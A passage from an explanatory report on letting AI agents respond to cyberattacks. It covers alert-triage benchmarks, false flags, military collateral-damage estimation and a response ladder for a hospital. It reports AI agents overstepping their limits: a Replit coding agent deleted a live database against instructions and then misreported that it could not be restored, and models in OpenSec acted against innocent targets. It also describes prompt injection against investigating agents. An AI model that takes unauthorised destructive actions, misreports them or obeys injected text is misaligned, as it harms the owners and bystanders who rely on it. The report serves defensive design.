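Suppose 50 of the 1,000 false alarms come from jobs like this and pass every check. After the third check, about 50 harmless events and 8.5 malicious ones remain. Each remaining event then has about a 14% chance of being malicious, but the agent still calculates 99%.

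Authorised security testing causes the same problem. *ADR* (2026), which describes a detection system for companies' AI agents, reports that analysts judged 34% of the alerts sent to them to be real and malicious, 49% false, and 17% real but harmless. The real but harmless alerts came mainly from the company's own testers. A test attack can be technically identical to a real one, in which case only a record of who authorised it distinguishes the two.

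AI agents can also share blind spots. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,247 alerts to five investigation methods that all used the language model GPT-4.1. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, about 9 would have gone undetected by all five. But at least one method caught each of the remaining 199, and all five never mistook the same harmless alert for an attack, so using different methods still had some value.

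Asking a model to reconsider its own answers made its decisions worse overall. On review, one method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, while another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. A useful second check needs different evidence, such as a maintenance calendar the attacker cannot edit or a phone call to the contractor.

### How well do AI agents investigate alerts?

Published false-alarm rates for ordinary security tools vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research putting them near 99% and industry reports putting them at 40–45%. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a false alarm, since a rule may correctly match a suspicious pattern that legitimate activity produced.

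AI agents could serve as the second check, but some have a false alarm rate far above the 1% in the hospital calculation. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 simulated cases based on real incident patterns. The agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents, compared with 85–90% for experienced analysts, but dismissed only 73.4% of false alarms, within the human range of 70–80%. As the hospital's second check, it would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to only about 3.5%.

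Other results look much better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 judged 98% of 100 alerts correctly. However, half of those alerts were real attacks, compared with 1% at the hospital. If GPT-5 missed 2% of real attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless alerts, it would raise the share of the hospital's flagged alerts that are real attacks to about 33%. Deeper investigation was harder, and the best model answered every question correctly in only 8 of 25 incidents.

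The five methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed 40% to 70% of attack alerts. Often the agent searched for related activity, found nothing, and treated this as a sign that the alert was harmless. One method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when they found something. The team then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides, with stronger evidence required to dismiss an alert. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and passed on about 1% of harmless ones.

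That is close to the second check in the hospital calculation, but the test was probably too easy. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that forwarded every alert from those two rules would have beaten all the agents.

More recent models still miss attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and found that a language model removed 90% of false alarms but dismissed 31–44% of the attacks it saw. A fixed policy that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts made the model much safer. When the model was Gemini 4, it dismissed none of the 25 attacks left for it to judge in three simulated networks, and four attacks in three new networks. The complete system still found only about 60% of attacks, and 17% of attacks of types it had not been tuned for.

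Results from working systems are scarcer and harder to interpret. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports that customers judged 80.1% of an agent's alerts correct. That figure comes from 1,088 grades by 208 of the tens of thousands of organisations that had the agent, and customers may have been more inclined to grade some alerts than others. The agent's median investigation took 28 minutes, which is too long to stop an attack that finishes in ten.

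An agent may lack local knowledge that human analysts have. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), experienced analysts at a university's security centre used an AI assistant that could search records but not change anything. Across 108 cases, the analysts kept its verdict in 67% and deleted its recommended action in 31%. They never added a stronger action. Fifteen of the alerts that the assistant found uncertain and the analysts closed as harmless involved the same tunnelling service. The traffic looked suspicious, but the analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, which the assistant could not have learned from its tools. The study does not measure accuracy, since the analysts read the assistant's report before deciding. But it suggests that a hospital should write down what its staff know about normal activity before it lets an agent act.

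The most worrying results come from *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), which put four leading models from late 2025 through 40 simulated incidents each, with tools to isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also acted against innocent targets. Depending on the model, between 45% and 82.5% of incidents included at least one wrong action. The models had checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38–54% of their actions. The instructions listed every containment tool, which may have encouraged the models to use them, and newer models may be more careful. Still, an agent can identify an attack correctly and shut down the wrong target, so a detection test alone provides little evidence about whether it is safe to let the agent act.

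### False flags and innocent relays

Evidence can be ambiguous by accident, but attackers also plant misleading evidence. A *false flag* is an operation designed to look like somebody else's.

During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware disabled many of the organisers' computers. The malware contained data that matched tools used by North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that this data did not fit the rest of the program and showed that somebody had copied it from the North Korean tools. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. An agent that compared the malware with a library of known tools could have identified North Korea with great confidence.

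Genuine evidence can also mislead. In 2019 the NCSC and the NSA reported that Turla, a hacking group linked to Russia, had taken over an Iranian group's tools and servers and used them against its own victims. A victim who traced such an attack would have found real Iranian tools, and perhaps a real Iranian server, that pointed to the wrong country.

Attacks relayed through innocent people's machines are more common than elaborate deceptions. In 2024 the FBI cleaned up a network of more than 200,000 devices controlled by Chinese hackers, which consisted largely of ordinary people's routers, cameras and other equipment. If an attack came through one of these devices, an agent could correctly identify the device as part of the attack but would be wrong to treat its owner, who had done nothing wrong, as an enemy.

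Governments have taken weeks to years to name the state behind an attack:

- The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures after less than four weeks.
- Western governments blamed Russia for the 2022 attack on the Viasat satellite network after about eleven weeks.
- Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya, a destructive worm released in June 2017, after almost eight months.
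- They took two years and eight months to formally blame Russia for the Olympic attack.
- France took ten years to formally blame Russian military intelligence for the 2015 attack on the broadcaster TV5Monde, which a supposed Islamist group had claimed.

These delays overstate how long it takes to identify an attacker. Governments may know privately who was responsible but wait for allies, court cases or a convenient moment before saying so, and private companies often name a suspect sooner. AI may also speed up the technical work. But an agent that responds within seconds would have to decide before most of the evidence exists.

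### Attackers who want a response

An attacker may also provoke a response deliberately. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a doctor's username can lock the doctor out. If a system blocks any address that sends suspicious traffic, an attacker can sometimes get a legitimate partner blocked by forging the partner's address.

Someone who wants to make the hospital's records unavailable could therefore stage a convincing intrusion and let the agent isolate the records server, perhaps without breaking into it themselves. Better detection would not solve this, because the agent would already be right that the activity is malicious. The agent also has to consider whether its response would cause the harm the attacker wants.

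Attackers can also manipulate language models through *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in text that the model will read. An agent investigating a suspicious email has to read it, and the email might contain a fake note from the IT department naming a healthy server as infected. In Barnes's simulations, plausible instructions tailored to the situation influenced the models' actions in 15–25% of cases, while crude ones rarely worked. Canale tested the opposite trick and found that the model dismissed more attacks when attackers wrote innocent explanations into fields they controlled.

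Both tricks exploit evidence that the attacker can write. An agent should give such evidence little weight when it would justify taking severe action or dismissing an alert. Tricking an agent into striking another country's machine would be worse still, because a third party could do this to set two governments against each other.

### A standard that rises with the stakes

The simplest standard is a single threshold for every action, such as 95% certainty. It is easy to audit, but it does not account for how much harm a mistake would do. It would often prevent the agent from suspending a suspicious session for a minute, yet it would allow a deletion that had a 1 in 20 chance of being a mistake.

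A second option derives the threshold from the harm at stake. Let *B* be the harm that an action prevents if the agent is right, after subtracting the action's side effects, and *C* the harm it causes if the agent is wrong. With probability *p* of being right, the expected benefit is *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. The action is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The agent must be more than 90% sure if a mistake would do nine times as much harm as a correct action would prevent, but only more than 10% sure if a mistake would do a ninth as much. Permanent actions need more certainty because the harm from a mistake includes damage that nobody can undo when better evidence arrives. Long actions also need more certainty, so an agent might have enough evidence to isolate a server for five minutes but not all night.

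The formula shows why the standard should rise, but the agent would have to guess all three numbers. The formula also doesn't account for authority, since being 99.9% sure would not give a private hospital the right to disable a foreign server.

A third option is to require certain kinds of evidence before the agent acts. Software can check for that evidence more reliably than it can estimate a probability. The table gives one possible set of rules.

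| Action | What must be established | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, reversible block on the defender's network | The activity may be malicious, and interrupting it does little harm | One reliable detector |
| Wide or lengthy disruption of the defender's network | The activity is malicious, and the disruption is not what the attacker wants | Two sources that fail in different ways, at least one beyond the attacker's reach |
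| Permanent deletion on the defender's network | This particular file or program is hostile | The same, plus a saved copy or a person's confirmation |
| Action on an outside machine | The machine is taking part now | Confirmation from its owner or host where possible, and legal authority |
| Countermeasure | A particular state is responsible | An intelligence assessment and a decision by officials |

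The evidence rules and the formula work best together. The rules keep an overconfident agent from acting on a single forged log, and the formula helps people decide which actions belong in which row. An agent can also take a mild action to gain time to collect the evidence for a stronger one, as soldiers do at a checkpoint.

Any standard that uses percentages also needs *calibration*, meaning that when the agent reports 90% certainty, it should be right about nine times in ten. The hospital can test this for routine blocks, which happen often enough for it to count the mistakes. It can't do so for severe actions, because it would need hundreds of cases to tell an agent that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time, and it may face only a few serious attacks a year. Simulated attacks can supply more cases, but they only show how the agent handles tricks its testers thought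 of.

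## How can harm to bystanders be estimated before acting?

An agent can identify the attacker correctly and still not know who else its response would hurt. Armed forces have the same problem when they plan to bomb one building in a town, and the US military uses a formal method called *collateral damage estimation* to address it. The 2015 version from the Joint Chiefs of Staff is public. The current version dates from July 2024, and analysts qualify to use it in a five-day course, according to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026).

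### How the US military estimates collateral damage

The 2015 method starts from five questions:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or hazards such as chemical stores within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties are likely?
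5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

Analysts work through up to five levels. At each level they draw a danger area around the target and look for civilians and protected objects inside it. If they find none, they call the estimate "low" and stop. Otherwise they move to the next level, which usually shrinks the danger area by restricting the weapon.

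| Level | What the analyst asks | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the target identified, lawful and purely military, with nothing protected within range of any conventional US weapon? | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Would precision-guided weapons in general spare what is nearby? | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | Would one particular warhead, fuse and means of delivery spare it? | That combination, or a warhead with a smaller radius |
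| 4 | Would people inside nearby buildings be safe if the bomb exploded underground or inside the target? | The same, usually with a delayed fuse |
| 5 | How many civilian casualties are likely? | An attack within the casualty limit, sometimes only at certain hours |

At the first three levels, "low" means that a person standing unprotected in the open could still be seriously wounded, but the chance is below 10%. Using a smaller bomb or burying it deeper to meet the restrictions may fail to destroy the target.

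At level 5, analysts calculate casualties for each affected building:

*casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors or close to the explosion, and 0.25 for people in buildings that only the outer half of the danger area touches. Suppose a bomb would affect 2,000 square feet of a shop in that outer half, and the shop holds five people per 1,000 square feet by day. The estimate is 2 × 5 × 0.25 = 2.5, which analysts round up to 3. If the shop is empty at night, the night estimate is zero. A commander whose rules of engagement set a limit of two casualties could attack only at night.

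If the estimate exceeds the limit at every hour, the attack needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the president, unless they have delegated that power. Some attacks need higher-level approval even when the casualty estimate is low, for instance because they might release a toxic cloud or the weapon's effects might cross a border.

The Pentagon removed the numerical limit from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the outlet that having such a limit forces officials to discuss how many casualties are acceptable. A numerical limit also helps with software, because an agent can compare its estimate with the limit and refer the decision to a person when the estimate is higher.

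### Where the estimates go wrong

The method leaves out passing cars and pedestrians, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, such as a bomb setting off a hidden ammunition store. The Joint Chiefs note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, which a better calculation of blast radius can't prevent.

On 17 March 2017, US forces in Mosul, Iraq, bombed a building to kill two snipers on its second floor. The bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State group had planted, and 105 civilians died. Defense Daily reports that bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and that planners skipped even an informal estimate of civilian harm because the snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres. They also thought few civilians were likely to be inside. The investigating officer concluded that the commander would have refused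 the strike if he had known how many people were there.

An agent under attack could make the same mistakes by skipping the estimate to save time or by assuming there are no bystanders because it lacks information about them.

Even when analysts do make estimates, their accuracy is unclear. Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* (2018) pointed out that nobody had tested the process against real outcomes, although a Joint Staff study had urged this in 2010. The Pentagon says it routinely updates the method with data from weapons and strikes. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office, describes 2025 explosive tests that measured debris from buried bombs and a growing archive of strike records for checking the military's weapon-effects software. This work should improve the blast figures, but the Mosul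 strike went wrong mainly because planners did not know who and what was in the building.

The Pentagon has cut back its work on that problem. A programme launched in 2022 called for real-time maps of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack, but *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) found that the department had also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Faster assessments aren't necessarily more accurate, and officials need records of past harm to check whether they are.

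### Why distance is a poor guide on a network

Some of the military method would suit a defensive agent. Specialists work out danger areas in advance, so a pilot or soldier with little time can look up a radius instead of calculating it. Hospital engineers could also work out in advance what would happen if the agent isolated each server. The military's no-strike list could become a list of machines the agent must never touch, and "night attack only" could become a rule that the agent may restart a server only when the clinic that uses it is closed.

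The 2015 method excludes cyber operations, so its calculation does not carry over to them. The US military had no joint method for cyber operations at the time. According to an appendix, commands were to develop one with US Cyber Command, based on the same five questions. The Pentagon now has software called COLE, which models networks and predicts the effects of cyber operations. DOT&E describes it as a tool for planning attacks and finding weaknesses, and discusses collateral damage mainly in connection with physical weapons.

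Physical distance limits the damage from a bomb, but according to the appendix, it may matter less on a network than the number of links to the next system or how similar its software is. If the agent isolates the hospital's login server, a clinic 50 miles away may have to close while the machine in the next rack runs normally. A faulty command that crashes a program on one machine can crash every machine running the same version.

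Bystanders are also harder to identify online than around a physical target. Military analysts study aerial images, which should normally be less than 90 days old, and most buildings don't move. Online, hundreds of websites can share one internet address, and a hosting company can move a customer to another machine in minutes. The hospital's agent could search public records of which website names have pointed to the rented server's address. That might reveal the pharmacy, but it would miss a customer who only stores files on the server.

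The harm may also appear long after the agent acts. If the agent isolates a server at three in the morning, complaints may not come until the day shift starts. A payroll program that runs once a month might fail two weeks later, and a broken backup can go unnoticed until somebody needs it. Seeing no trouble in the first ten minutes is therefore weak evidence that the action was harmless.

Even the meaning of "damage" is less obvious. Romanosky and Goldman (2017), in *Understanding Cyber Collateral Damage*, argue that unintended effects on data alone can count as collateral damage. By that standard, an agent that corrupted the pharmacy's order history would cause collateral damage even if the site never went offline.

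### Tools for predicting and limiting harm

An *asset inventory* lists each machine, what it does, who is responsible for it and what software it runs. The agent can use it to look up what an action would interrupt. Inventories go out of date quickly, and the machines missing from them are often old ones that people are reluctant to change, such as a computer that controls a scanner.

A *dependency graph* adds the connections. Each service is a point, and an arrow runs from it to everything it needs. To find out who would suffer if the agent isolated the records server, a program follows the arrows backwards:

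1. It finds the services that use the server directly, such as the ward terminals and the prescribing system.
2. It finds what depends on those services, such as a machine that dispenses drugs according to electronic prescriptions.
3. It repeats the search until it finds nothing new.
4. It marks the services with a working substitute, such as a second copy of the records in another building.

Engineers can draw much of the graph automatically by recording which machines talk to each other. But a week of traffic won't show a connection that is active only once a year or when the main system fails. Traffic also doesn't show how badly a service needs what it receives. The ward terminals may contact both the records server and a clock server every minute, but nurses could work without the clock server for days. Staff have to supply that information, and engineers can test whether they are right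 by deliberately switching a service off during an exercise.

*Simulation* lets the agent try a response on a copy of the system before using it on the real one. The FBI did this on a small scale when it tested its deletion command on its own Exchange server. A copy is only as accurate as the inventory and graph used to build it, and nobody can build a faithful copy of a foreign server without having seen what is on it.

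A *staged roll-out* applies an action to a few machines first and continues only if they stay healthy. A fault that crashes every machine will show up on the first one, but a trial on 100 machines has only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of catching a fault that crashes only the one machine in 1,000 with an unusual setting. Staging also gives the attacker more time on the machines the agent has not reached yet. It works better for deleting malware from 500 laptops than for isolating a single records server, although the agent could first block new connections to that server without disconnecting the doctors who are already logged in.

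*Reversibility* limits how long the harm lasts. An agent can save a copy of a file before deleting it, or set a block to expire after ten minutes. It also needs a way to send the "undo" command that its own action won't block, because a server cut off from the whole network can't receive the command. Even then, some consequences are permanent, such as a pharmacy customer missing a dose.

### A simple estimate for the hospital

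Once the agent has a list of affected services, it can estimate the harm with a sum:

*expected harm = the sum, over all affected services, of (probability of disruption × hours of disruption × cost per hour)*

Take an invented scale on which an unchecked attack on the hospital does 100 units of damage. "Cost" covers harm to patients as well as money. Suppose that isolating the records server would last two hours:

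| Affected service | Probability | Hours | Cost per hour | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading records on the wards | 100% | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Prescribing | 90% | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Delivery of laboratory results | 50% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | | **30** |

Cutting the session would do much less expected harm than disabling the foreign server. If there is a 10% chance that cutting it interrupts somebody's legitimate work, and that work then waits ten hours with a harm of 1 per hour, the expected harm is 1. Disabling the server would certainly take down the pharmacy's ordering site. If the site stays down for 24 hours with a harm of 2.5 per hour, the total harm is 60.

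The agent also needs to estimate how much of the attack each response would stop:

| Response | Harm from the response | Who bears that harm | Attack damage prevented | Attack damage left | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | Nobody | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Cut the session | 1 | A legitimate user | 50% | 50 | 51 |
| Isolate the records server | 30 | Patients and staff | 90% | 10 | 40 |
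| Disable the foreign server | 60 | The pharmacy and its customers | 95% | 5 | 65 |

The column showing who bears the harm is as important as the totals. If the hospital counted only its own losses, disabling the foreign server would seem to do 5 units of harm instead of 65 and would look like the best response by far. An agent that minimises its owner's losses will tend to push harm onto outsiders unless somebody makes it count their losses too. The totals also assume that the attack is real. If the traffic is a contractor's backup, isolating the records server still does 30 units of harm without preventing any.

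The hospital could get some of these figures from maintenance logs, which record how long a server takes to come back, and from exercises that show which services fail without it. To estimate the harm per hour of downtime, it would mostly have to ask doctors and managers what they could not do, and how soon that would endanger someone. Simulated attacks give a rough idea of how much damage each response prevents, but a real attacker may reconnect faster than the testers did.

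Outside studies are of limited help. KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks*, a study for the British government, examined how the cost of attacks varies by sector, size of firm and type of attack. Such figures can help estimate the damage an unchecked attack would do, but not the cost of losing a particular server for an hour on a Tuesday night. Published losses from large incidents are also often unreliable, because news reports repeat numbers without explaining where they came from. The hospital would know least about the pharmacy, since it has no access to the pharmacy's sales or its patients' needs.

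Errors in the estimates multiply. If the length of the outage and the harm per hour could each be half or twice the estimate, the harm from isolating the records server could be anywhere from 7.5 to 120. At the upper end, the response would do more damage than the attack. Even a modest error can change which response is better, because isolation leads to less total harm than cutting the session only if the harm from isolation itself stays below 41. An agent should therefore report a range instead of a single figure.

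The formula's simplifications can also hide serious harm. It treats every hour as equally harmful, but ward staff may manage from memory for ten minutes and struggle after four hours. It leaves out permanent loss, so the agent has to add the harm from losing any data that nobody can restore. An average can also make a small chance of a death look like a minor inconvenience, which is a good reason to set a separate limit on the worst plausible outcome.

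### What defensive actions have broken

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week after it appeared, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. It was programmed to delete itself in 2004. Each copy searched for more computers to fix by sending test messages to huge numbers of addresses, and this traffic clogged the networks Welchia was supposed to protect. Welchia disrupted check-in at Air Canada, and in September it shut down the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants for several hours.

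Welchia did little harm to any single machine. An estimate for one machine would have missed the danger, because every repaired machine added traffic and there was no limit on which services could be affected. An agent that copies itself or repeats an action needs a cap on the total number of machines and messages as well as a limit for each one.

In April 2010, a McAfee antivirus update wrongly flagged an essential Windows file as malware. Computers that lost the file restarted repeatedly or dropped off the network, and some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations. Removing one file from one computer is a mild action on most response ladders, but doing so by mistake on thousands of machines at once shut down services that no attacker had touched.

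The largest case so far came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file describing new attack techniques to look for. The file led the company's software to expect 21 inputs when it received only 20, so the software read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers went down, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That count badly understates the harm, because many of the computers belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion.

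Researchers at the University of California, San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose networks they could measure. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, such as those providing access to records or medical scans. The researchers could not prove from their network scans that CrowdStrike had caused every failure, but the timing was consistent with that.

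Several of the safeguards described above failed or were missing. CrowdStrike's automated check approved the faulty file because the checking program also had a fault. The company sent the file to everyone at once, although it let customers delay updates to the main software. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and engineers would have had a chance to stop the rollout. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. The action was reversible in principle, but the harm lasted for days because many computers crashed before they could download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. About 97% of the company's Windows installations were working again six days later.

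None of these programs was an AI agent that chose its own response. The best-known failures of AI agents come from software development, where companies have been quicker to let them change live systems. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives, although the database's owner, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the database. An agent's statement about whether an action can be reversed is therefore weak evidence, and engineers should test the recovery before they rely on it.

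Amazon had a longer outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. A service that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours in one region of China. Amazon blamed the engineer's overly broad permissions, not the AI, and said it had since begun requiring a second person's review for access to live systems.

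## How would a response ladder be written and enforced in software?

A *response ladder* turns estimates of certainty and harm into rules a program can follow. Each rung is a class of actions, and software must check that a rung's conditions are met before the agent uses it. Somebody therefore has to write down numbers that a human defender would normally leave to judgement.

### A seven-rung ladder for the hospital

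The two tables show one possible ladder for the hospital. Harm includes harm to outsiders and is measured on the same invented scale as before, where an unchecked attack does 100 units of damage. On rungs 3 to 5, certainty means the probability that the activity is malicious. The thresholds are examples, and a real hospital would have to choose its own.

| Rung | Action | Certainty needed | Harm limit | Can the agent undo it? |
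|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Record more detail and save evidence | Any unusual event | 0 | Yes, by deleting the extra records |
| 2. Pause | Hold a session and ask the user to confirm it by another route | One detector's alarm | 1 | Yes, within seconds |
| 3. Cut | End the session and block its address | 20% | 10 | Yes, though some work may be late |
| 4. Lock | Lock an account or stop a program | 50% | 15 | Yes, though unsaved work may be lost |
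| 5. Isolate | Take a server off the network | 90%, with one source the attacker cannot alter | 35 | Yes, if the reconnect command has its own route |
| 6. Delete | Remove a file from the hospital's network | 95% that this particular file is hostile | 10 | Only from a saved copy |
| 7. Reach outside | Act on a machine that somebody else owns | 99% that the machine is taking part now, with its owner or host confirming this where possible | 5 | It must be able to |

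| Rung | Who authorises it | When it expires | What triggers a step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Pre-authorised | After 24 hours | Somebody explains the event |
| 2. Pause | Pre-authorised | After 1 minute | The user confirms the session |
| 3. Cut | Pre-authorised | After 10 minutes, renewable twice | The contractor confirms the work, or the attempts to reconnect stop |
| 4. Lock | Pre-authorised, except for accounts that clinical staff are using | After 1 hour | The user gets a new password, or engineers clear the program |
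| 5. Isolate | The on-call engineer, plus a senior doctor if patient care depends on the server | After 2 hours | A milder measure would now be enough, or the harm passes the limit |
| 6. Delete | The on-call engineer | Once the named file is gone | The file proves legitimate, so the agent restores the copy |
| 7. Reach outside | The machine's owner, or officials with legal power over it | On the date in the consent or legal order | The attack stops, the action affects another customer, or the owner withdraws consent |

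Deletion comes after isolation because it may be permanent, so the ladder allows less harm and asks for more certainty.

The agent may skip rungs. If an attacker will finish encrypting the records in two minutes, a one-minute pause may waste half the time available. The agent may move up when the current rung has failed or would clearly be too slow, provided every condition of the higher rung holds. If any condition isn't met, the agent stays on the current rung and refers the decision to a person, who may not answer in time.

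Moving down the ladder is difficult because an attacker who knows that blocks last ten minutes can wait for them to expire. The ladder therefore limits how many times the agent can renew a block before it must refer the decision, and requires the agent to keep observing for a day. If the same activity returns, the agent can go straight back to the rung that worked, as long as that rung's conditions still hold.

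The two-hour limit on isolation creates a worse dilemma if nobody answers the agent's messages. Reconnecting the server could let the attacker back in, but leaving it isolated does more harm to patients every hour. The ladder needs a rule, set in advance, for which of these the agent will do. One compromise is to bring back a read-only copy, so that doctors can look up allergies but nobody can alter them. An attacker who still has access could read them too.

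The hospital needs limits on total harm as well as on each action, such as five locked accounts an hour and 35 units of harm per incident. If locking one account does one unit of harm, locking 60 does as much as disabling the foreign server. The Welchia worm's small repairs added up in the same way.

Engineers cannot fill in these tables alone, because they don't know how long a surgeon can work without records. In the NCSC's post on defending with agents, Dave Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all defensive problems are political problems". Here, the problem is getting doctors, managers and engineers to agree on whose work the agent may interrupt.

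A ladder that ranks responses by severity is different from a scale of autonomy. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) grades AI systems on five levels, from fixed answers to continuous planning and learning, and associates more autonomy with more risk. But a simple script can wipe a disk, and a highly autonomous agent may have permission only to read logs. A hospital could reasonably give its agent a lot of freedom on the first two rungs of the ladder and almost none on the last two.

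### Choosing between permitted responses

The ladder determines what the agent may do, but several responses may be permitted at once. A simple way to compare them is to calculate the net benefit of each:

*net benefit = probability that the attack is real × damage prevented − harm from the response*

Cutting the session prevents 50 units of damage and does 1 unit of harm. Isolating the records server prevents 90 and does 30, and disabling the foreign server prevents 95 and does 60. The probabilities come from the hospital's three checks. After the second check, for example, the probability is 0.485, so isolation scores 0.485 × 90 − 30, or about 14.

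| Evidence so far | Probability of a real attack | Cut the session | Isolate the records server | Disable the foreign server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector's alarm | 1% | −0.5 | −29 | −59 |
| Two checks agree | 48.5% | 23 | 14 | −14 |
| Three checks agree | 98.8% | 48 | 59 | 34 |

Doing nothing scores zero, so after a single alarm the agent should only watch or pause the session. After two checks it should cut the session, and after three checks, isolation scores highest.

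Greater certainty favours a stronger step because a response does the same harm whether or not the attack is real, but helps only if it is. Each extra percentage point of certainty adds 0.5 to the score for cutting the session and 0.9 to the score for isolation. Isolation does more harm, so it scores lower than cutting the session until certainty reaches 72.5%. Its score is positive above 33%, so between those two figures it is better than doing nothing but worse than cutting the session.

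Disabling the foreign server never has the best score, however certain the agent is, because it prevents at most 5 more units of damage than isolation but does 30 more units of harm.

The scores are accurate only if the probabilities are. If the three checks share a blind spot, such as the contractor's odd-looking backup, the agent may calculate a probability of 98.8% when the true figure is about 14%. Isolation would then have a true score of −17, while cutting the session would still score 6. A mild action does much better when the agent is overconfident, which is one reason to require 90% for isolation even though the formula gives a threshold of only 72.5%.

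The harm figure for cutting the session is also too simple. It is based on a 10% chance of interrupting legitimate work, but if the traffic is the contractor's backup, the agent is certain to interrupt it, and the harm is 10. If cutting off a real attacker harms nobody, the score at a 48.5% probability of attack falls from 23 to 19, and the action is worthwhile only when that probability is above about 17%. The ladder's threshold of 20% is slightly higher.

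The scores must change as the attack develops. Suppose the attacker reconnects immediately, so that cutting the session again would prevent only 10% of the damage. At 48.5% certainty, a second cut scores 4 and isolation still scores 14, so the formula now selects isolation even though the agent has learned nothing new about whether the attack is real. The ladder forbids isolation at that level of certainty, so the agent must gather more evidence or refer the decision.

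### What a positive score leaves out

At 98.8% certainty, disabling the foreign server scores 34. If a surgical team needed the records and nobody could isolate the server holding them, the formula would rank disabling the foreign server above doing nothing. A private hospital that disabled it would probably still be committing a crime. A government would need a justification under international law, which would depend on facts the formula doesn't include, such as whether a state was responsible and whether there was another way to protect the patients.

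The score is also unfair to outsiders because it adds together different people's gains and losses. The hospital would gain about 94 units, while the pharmacy and its customers would lose 60. The pharmacy and its customers did not agree to this, and the formula doesn't require the hospital to compensate them. Doubling the weight of their losses would make the score negative (94 − 120 = −26), but somebody would have to choose the weight, and a large enough benefit to the hospital could still outweigh any harm to the pharmacy.

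Applying the legal and ethical limits before scoring any action is safer. The software removes every action that the hospital has no authority to take, then every action that exceeds a harm limit, and scores only the rest. Rung 7 allows at most 5 units of harm, and disabling the whole foreign server would exceed that limit, so the software removes that action without scoring it.

The highest-scoring response may also be harsher than necessary. At 98.8% certainty, isolation scores 11 points higher than cutting the session but causes 29 more units of harm to patients and staff. If cutting the session would keep the attacker out until an engineer arrived, isolation would be unnecessary. A designer could tell the agent to choose the mildest response that reduces the expected damage below a set level, and use the score only to break ties.

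### From cost-sensitive response to learning agents

The hospital calculation is an example of *cost-sensitive intrusion response*, which compares the cost of an attack with the cost of responding to it. Researchers have studied this approach for more than two decades. In 2002, Wenke Lee and colleagues proposed that a system should respond to an intrusion only if the expected damage was at least as great as the cost of responding, and otherwise just record it. They also counted the cost of treating a legitimate user as an intruder. The same year, Thomas Toth and Christopher Kruegel modelled the dependencies between a network's users and services so that a program could pick the least disruptive response.

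An auditor can check such a calculation by hand, which is a big advantage, but its simplest form evaluates only one action at a time. Cutting the session might warn the attacker to hide, while watching for another minute might reveal a second stolen password. To account for these later effects, someone would have to estimate the value of every sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows very quickly.

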